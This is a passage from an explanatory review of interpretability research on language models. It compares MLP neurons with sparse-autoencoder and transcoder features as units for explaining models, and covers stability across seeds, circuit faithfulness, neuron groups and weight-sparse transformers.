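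The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%, and more often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed.

Individual unstable features changed direction between seeds, but together they spanned nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs almost always recovered the 80, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run found the plane but learned different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues do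 not claim that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

The type of autoencoder also matters. These are their results for GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity:

| Autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

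Paulo and Belrose had also found that L1 autoencoders were more consistent. Here the consistency comes with worse reconstruction, so it is not a clear reason to prefer them. Longer training reduced the share of unstable TopK features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

These results are more encouraging than the 42% figure, but the two are hard to compare because Paulo and Belrose used a larger dictionary on a different model and also required the encoder directions to match. In 768 dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.7, so even 42% is far above chance.

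#### Are features more repeatable than neurons?

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two transformers trained with different seeds. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that neurons differ between the models partly because each model mixes shared features differently. But each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512, so good matches were easier to find for features.

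*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives conditions under which this explanation would be right. If two networks store the same features, few features are active at once, and different sparse combinations stay clearly distinct after each network mixes them, an exact recovery method returns the same features from both networks, up to order and sign. Individual neurons can match poorly even then. For uncorrelated features, a neuron that represents one feature has a correlation of only 0.58 with a neuron that mixes it equally with two others.

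The experiments used small networks that stored up to 64 artificial features. Replacing neurons with autoencoder features made two networks match each other much better when they had 16 or 32 neurons, but worse when they had eight, perhaps because the eight-neuron networks had fewer features in common.

Real autoencoders do not recover features exactly. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 autoencoders trained on artificial data with 256 known features. None recovered all of them, and only 0.42% of the possible matches reached the required similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered most of their artificial features almost perfectly, so success evidently depends heavily on the data and training settings.

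### Different sizes, different features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the same GPT-2 layer, with 768 to 98,304 features, and then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 features with no close match in the 768-feature dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

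The other features in a larger dictionary mostly represented, in finer detail, what a smaller one had already captured. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing with base64, a way of writing data as text. Their 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, while their 4,096-feature dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, including blue squares. If the two directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the separate features have a total strength of 2, while the combined feature has a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the combined feature,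 even if colour and shape are independent. Combining features also helps under TopK, because the combined feature uses one of the k places instead of two.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. These representations explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but that is enough to show that many features can be broken down further.

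Bricken and colleagues suggest that dictionaries of different sizes show the same features at different resolutions, which would make choosing the right size less important. This explanation fits feature splitting better than feature combination. A feature for blue squares is more specific than one for blue, but it doesn't help explain a model that handles colour and shape separately.

### Dictionaries of untrained networks

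A dictionary could also contain clear features that reflect little of what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained word embeddings, while others had random ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a word occurred, which removed the connection between words and activations.

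For 100 features from each dictionary, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the same model then used the explanation to try to identify which marked words had activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random and trained transformers were similar. The control scored close to chance.

Random weights can preserve the sparse structure of text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists the strengths of the few active features. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same strengths. An autoencoder may therefore recover features of the text that the network has only passed along.

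In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to one word or a few, while the later layers of trained models had features that covered many words and were still easy to explain. Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores are poor evidence of learned computation. They do not conclude that dictionaries of trained models contain nothing more than those of random models.

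Repeatability distinguishes the two cases better. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed and unstable ones dominated, although automatic explanations could still score highly. A feature's effects on the model's output also help distinguish them, because the autoencoder isn't trained on those effects. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

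### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model, but not how an MLP block turns its input into its output. To trace how one feature affects another through the block, a researcher has to account for all the neurons in between, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in the input.

A *transcoder* replaces the block with a wider, sparser one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the form

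TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec,

where x is now the input to the MLP block. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus an L1 penalty on the transcoder's features.

The transcoder is trained only on the block's input and output. Changing the neurons in a way that preserves the block's function, such as rescaling a ReLU neuron or flipping the sign of a SwiGLU neuron, therefore leaves its training target the same. An autoencoder trained on the MLP activations would have a different target after such a change. Rotating the residual stream rotates the transcoder's input and output, but its weights can compensate, as an autoencoder's can.

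Transcoders, however, rely on an assumption about neurons that autoencoders don't. The assumption is that a sum of separate units, each reading one direction and writing another, can approximate the block well with only a few units active at a time. A transcoder therefore has the structure of an ordinary ReLU layer, with learned units replacing the original neurons. Even if it approximates the block well on typical text, the block may compute its output differently.

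The benefit is a simple account of how features connect. If we leave out attention and normalisation, an earlier feature contributes

(its strength) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

to a later one. Only the strength depends on the input, so the dot product describes the connection once and for all. The same calculation with word embeddings shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one GPT-2 feature, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could identify it as a detector of mainly Polish surnames without looking at any text.

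In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, 41 of 50 transcoder features were judged interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder trained on the block's input. The difference is too small to show that either method is better, but the result suggests that features describing the block's computation are no harder to understand than features describing its input.

The later paper *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. It also describes a cross-layer version that predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLP blocks, and so does not require a feature's effects to be confined to the block whose input it reads.

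*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats a gated MLP block itself as a narrow transcoder. When a neuron's gate value g is large and positive, its activation is close to gu, where u is its other value. If u is also large in magnitude, the activation is strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u. The paper therefore counts each neuron as two features, one that reads the sum of the neuron's two input vectors and one that reads their difference. Keeping only the largest of these features on each input gives a sparse description without a learned dictionary. The paper argues that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. This would be notable evidence for the neuron axes, because a transcoder has no access to them during training.

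## Are neurons or dictionary features the better unit for explaining language models?

Training a dictionary is only worth the effort if its features explain a model better than the model's neurons do. One way to compare them is to choose a model behavior and count how many units of each kind are needed to explain it. Researchers call a small set of units that explains a behavior, together with the connections between them, a *circuit*.

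Arora and colleagues made this comparison for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons in each. After an opening such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should score "have" higher than "has". They used four sentence templates, some with a relative clause. For each template, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular noun and one with a plural, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

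### How to score a circuit

To remove a unit, Arora and colleagues replaced its activation with its average over a dataset. Let m be the correct verb's score minus the incorrect verb's score. They then calculated two quantities:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit kept − m with all units removed) / (m in the intact model − m with all units removed)

completeness = (m with only the circuit removed − m with all units removed) / (m in the intact model − m with all units removed).

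Suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 with all units removed. If keeping only the circuit gives 3.8 and removing only the circuit gives 0.2, the faithfulness is 0.95 and the completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Both numbers are necessary because a model may have two sets of neurons that can each perform the task. Either set would be perfectly faithful, but removing it would change m little.

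A neuron circuit contains only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running when the neurons outside the circuit are removed. The same neuron at two different words counts as two units.

### Activations and outputs

MLP activations have privileged axes, but MLP outputs do not, because W_out maps them to residual stream coordinates. If privileged axes make better units, circuits built from activations should be smaller than circuits built from output coordinates.

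Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP output coordinates, even though Llama has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates to choose from. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier circuit studies had used the outputs as their neuron baseline, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

The gap can be so large because a single neuron's output is spread across many coordinates. Suppose only one neuron in a layer matters, its output vector points in a random direction, and a later layer reads that direction. Keeping the neuron preserves the whole effect. Preserving 90% of the effect with output coordinates requires the largest 44% of them, or about 1,800 out of 4,096. The ratio of coordinates to neurons is lower when several neurons in a layer matter, because they share the same coordinates.

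The model's symmetries are also a reason to prefer activations to output coordinates. Arora and colleagues ranked units by attribution scores, which multiply the change in a unit's activation by the effect of a small change on m. If we double a neuron's activation and halve its output weights, the first factor doubles and the second halves, so the score stays the same. Flipping the neuron's sign doesn't change the score either. Equivalent models therefore have the same neuron circuits. However, rotating the residual stream changes which output coordinates score highest.

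Arora and colleagues offer the privileged basis as a hypothesis. In their appendix, they report that the scores of MLP activations varied more and had more extreme values than those of the other representations, so a few top units could account for more of the total. The top activations also came from layers throughout the model, whereas the top output coordinates came mostly from the last two layers.

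Because W_out is linear, the scores of a block's activations add up to the same total as the scores of its output coordinates, as long as both use the same gradient. The two bases divide that total differently, and we would expect a privileged basis to affect this division. But the activations also have more dimensions than the outputs, which could affect it too. A cleaner test would rotate the activations at random just before W_out, fold the inverse rotation into W_out, and look for circuits among the rotated directions. If the neuron axes are responsible for the small circuits, the circuits found in the rotated directions should be larger.

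### How neurons caught up with features

For dictionary features, Arora and colleagues used Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. At first, circuits still had to be somewhat larger when built from neurons than from features. The scores in this comparison came from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the activations for the two sentences.

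They then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one gradient, calculated as if the attention weights, the normalisation factor and the sigmoid part of SiLU were constants. Each gated neuron then becomes a product of two linear functions. Multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results would count that product twice, so RelP halves the gradient. For example, if the factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but the sum without halving is 12.

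With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with features. RelP also slightly improved the circuits of features trained on MLP outputs, but not those of residual-stream features.

The result therefore depends on the attribution method, though only to a limited extent. Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the original model, so a circuit that passes is genuine however they found it. A better search can only reveal smaller circuits, so the reported sizes are upper limits for both neurons and features. With a search better suited to features, feature circuits could again turn out smaller than neuron circuits.

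The feature circuits look smaller than they are because they could include the dictionary's reconstruction error as a unit, and one such unit contains everything the dictionary missed at that point. The choice of model does not seem critical, since neurons were also competitive with features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, a dictionary four times as large made little difference.

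Subject-verb agreement may be an especially favourable task for neurons. The answer depends on whether one noun is singular or plural, and that noun has a fixed position in each template. Agreement is also the kind of frequent, exact computation that Shilov and colleagues suspect models handle with dedicated neurons.

### Is a small circuit easy to understand?

Two hundred neurons are a small fraction of the model's 458,752, but they can have many connections. When Arora and colleagues removed connections as well as neurons, they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

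Some of the neurons are hard to name too. In a 500-unit circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, one neuron responded to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task. Another had positive activations for the English word "it" and negative ones for various Russian nouns and pronouns. The automatic description of a third was about the word "Times". That description may be poor, or the neuron may contribute to agreement in a way that its strongest activations don't show.

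#### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues also studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier traced these steps in a different model with cross-layer transcoders.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found. They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

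They also found a single "say a capital" neuron that could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. This is good evidence that some neurons have specific, understandable roles in reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is understandable, because they chose fewer than a tenth of its neurons, based on the neurons' descriptions. Even among these, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston.

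### Do the same units recur?

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, most of its units should recur across examples and differ from the units used for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A unit belonged to the task's shared circuit if it was selected in at least half of the examples.

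Typically, 3.9% of the neurons chosen for an example belonged to the shared circuit, compared with 88.6% when the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks. But the shared neurons were much more specific to their task than the shared heads and blocks were. Removing the neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. For heads and blocks, the difference was 0.7 points.

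For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani added features from residual-stream dictionaries. Specificity here is how much more accuracy the model lost on a task when they removed that task's own circuit than when they removed another task's, as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of an example's units that recur | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity | 29.7% | 28.3% |
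| Average size of the shared circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

Features recurred more often than neurons mainly because of the addition task, where the share that recurred was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Li and Subramani also tried a dictionary four times as large on three tasks, and it did not make features recur more often.

The selection rule produced much of the tenfold difference in size between the neuron and feature circuits, so the difference isn't a clear advantage for features. For neurons, the top 10% meant about 24,000 units per example. For features, Li and Subramani counted only those whose activation changed when they altered the input, so the top 10% meant between about 1,100 and 3,100. Removing the feature circuits still did about as much damage as removing the neuron circuits, which favours features. Comparing equal numbers of units would show whether fewer neurons would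 have done just as well.

Features of the residual stream also carry information from attention and all earlier layers, so removing one can affect more of the model's computation than removing one MLP neuron. The dictionaries left 6% to 53% of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani left this unexplained part unchanged when they removed features, so the model could still use any information in it.

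The low reuse of neurons is compatible with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found. Most of the 24,000 neurons probably have little effect, and their ranking can easily change from one example to the next. Some units should differ between examples anyway. In one task, Gemma had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. Removing the 256 features shared across examples left its accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example.

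A more serious problem is that the circuit depends on the method used to find it. For the same task, integrated gradients and RelP produced neuron circuits that shared only 16% of their combined neurons. Both can contain neurons that matter, but a researcher should be cautious about calling either one *the* circuit.

### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a task

Shilov and colleagues avoided choosing tasks in advance by looking for neurons that repeatedly matter together.

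1. They took 10 million pieces of text and scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their influence on the model's top prediction for the next token. In each layer, they kept the top five neurons.
2. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and divided the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons.
3. They tested the groups on another 10 million texts. Removing a group had to change the model's prediction substantially, while keeping it and removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged.

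One group of six neurons, spread across six layers with 86,016 neurons in total, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Keeping only these six and four others that are important for a large share of all texts barely changed most predictions. Removing the six substantially changed most predictions, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

Removing any one of the six also had almost no effect, because the others could compensate. Someone who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Groups are therefore a better unit than single neurons for some behaviours, though not for all. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron disrupted the prediction.

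For 10.3% of the new texts, at least one group passed the tests in at least one layer. In a smaller experiment, the figure was 9.9% for the real groups and 2.9% for groups with shuffled members, so the real groups are not just collections of influential neurons. But a group that passes in one layer explains only that layer's contribution, since the rest of the model runs normally. A single group passed in 12 or more layers at once for 3.3% of texts.

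Most of the groups also do fairly simple things. Among the groups that Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify, 42.3% complete common phrases such as "each other", and only 3.7% retrieve facts, copy from the text or calculate. Shilov and colleagues left out the last two layers because the scores there were less concentrated in a few neurons, but several of the highest-scoring neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit are in those layers. The unexplained texts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that the search missed.

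### Splitting a neuron into several directions

A researcher can also keep the neurons and try to separate their meanings. Avrahamy and colleagues do this using only a model's weights. They multiply a neuron's weight vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then calculate the kurtosis of these scores, which is high if a few are extreme. In two models, neurons already known to represent a single concept typically had a higher kurtosis than at least 90% of random neurons in the same layers.

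Their method, ROTATE, looks for a vector v of the same length as w that minimises

1 − cos(w, v) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU).

The cosine keeps v close to the original vector, while the kurtosis term favours directions that single out a few tokens. ROTATE then hides the tokens it has found and repeats the search 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results *vocabulary channels*. Rotating the residual stream leaves the token scores unchanged, so the method does not depend on the stream's arbitrary axes.

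A test of the channels used 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote a description of each channel, then texts that fitted it and texts that didn't. The texts that fitted activated the neuron significantly more than the texts that didn't for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. The range was 34% to 49% for dictionary features matched to the same neurons and described in the same way.

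The channels also seem to have separate effects. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from a neuron's output vector and had the model turn that vector into text, the channel's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. When they removed a different channel of the same neuron, those tokens appeared slightly more often.

This comparison shows that a neuron's own weights can be a better guide to what activates it than features learned elsewhere in the model. It doesn't show that channels explain the model better than dictionary features do, because the dictionaries were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues then chose the features whose directions best matched each neuron's weights.

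ROTATE makes neurons easier to describe, but not necessarily simpler. At 50 channels per weight vector, Llama's neurons would have about 23 million channels for their gate vectors alone. The channels also don't compute independently, because their contributions add up before the SiLU activation. If an input weakly matches two channels, the neuron's response depends on both.

### Training models with simpler connections

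Researchers can also train a model to have simpler units instead of looking for better units in an existing model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher has fewer paths to follow.

For a set of simple tasks, circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text similarly well. Removing a circuit's units, a tiny fraction of the network, severely damaged performance on its task. The residual stream's activations also became sparser as the weights did.

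Training a model so that most of its weights are zero gives the residual stream a privileged basis, even though no activation function acts on the stream. A random rotation of the stream would leave the model's function unchanged but make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the training favours some axes over others. The stream's coordinates are therefore reasonable units to study, unlike those in a standard transformer.

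Models with this simpler structure perform worse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports only that they retain some language-modelling capability. The 16-fold figure doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares models that predict text equally well. A model with most of its weights set to zero would normally have to be larger, or train for longer, to reach the same performance.

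The 2026 paper also finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. These findings do not directly explain models already trained in the usual way. Gao and colleagues try to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training it alongside the dense model, with linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. The maps must be accurate enough for a model that mixes sparse and dense layers to predict text.

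### What each unit offers in practice

For an existing language model, the main practical differences are these:

| | MLP neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of obtaining them | None | Usually a separate dictionary for each layer |
| Accuracy | Exact | Approximate, with some error left over |
| Where they are available | MLP blocks | Any activations, including the residual stream |
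| Do they change if the researcher starts again? | No | Yes, with the random seed and dictionary size |
| Common problem | Several meanings in one neuron | Splitting and absorption |

Features can suffer from absorption as well as splitting, where a general feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words starting with A might miss "apple" if the dictionary has a separate feature for apples. A feature's label can therefore be misleading too, even if it looks cleaner than a neuron's.

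The best argument for neurons is that they are part of the model. A researcher who removes one changes a step that the model performs, without having to decide how to handle reconstruction error. Neurons are also available at every stage of training, whereas a dictionary may need retraining as the model changes. Training dictionaries can limit research even on small models. Li and Subramani tested features on only one of their five models, mainly because the others would have needed more than a hundred new dictionaries.

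Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore learn as much as they can from the neuron basis first, and that new dictionary methods should have to outperform it. They also suggest that gated layers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP blocks for each token, may be making neurons sparser. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in a recent model have one main function, polysemanticity is also less of a drawback than it seemed.

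The best argument for dictionary features is that much of a model's computation happens outside neurons. In a standard transformer, attention and the residual stream have no privileged individual coordinates, so learned directions are a natural choice there. Even in MLP layers, features can reveal concepts that no single neuron represents well, such as Arabic script, for which Bricken and colleagues found a feature. Transcoders also let researchers describe how features connect across all inputs, apart from the effects of attention and normalisation.

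The choice between neurons and features depends on how well people can understand the units, as well as on how many units a circuit needs. A more useful comparison than circuit size alone would give people neuron and feature circuits of equal size, found with the same attribution method, and ask them to predict the model's behaviour on new text using only descriptions of the units.
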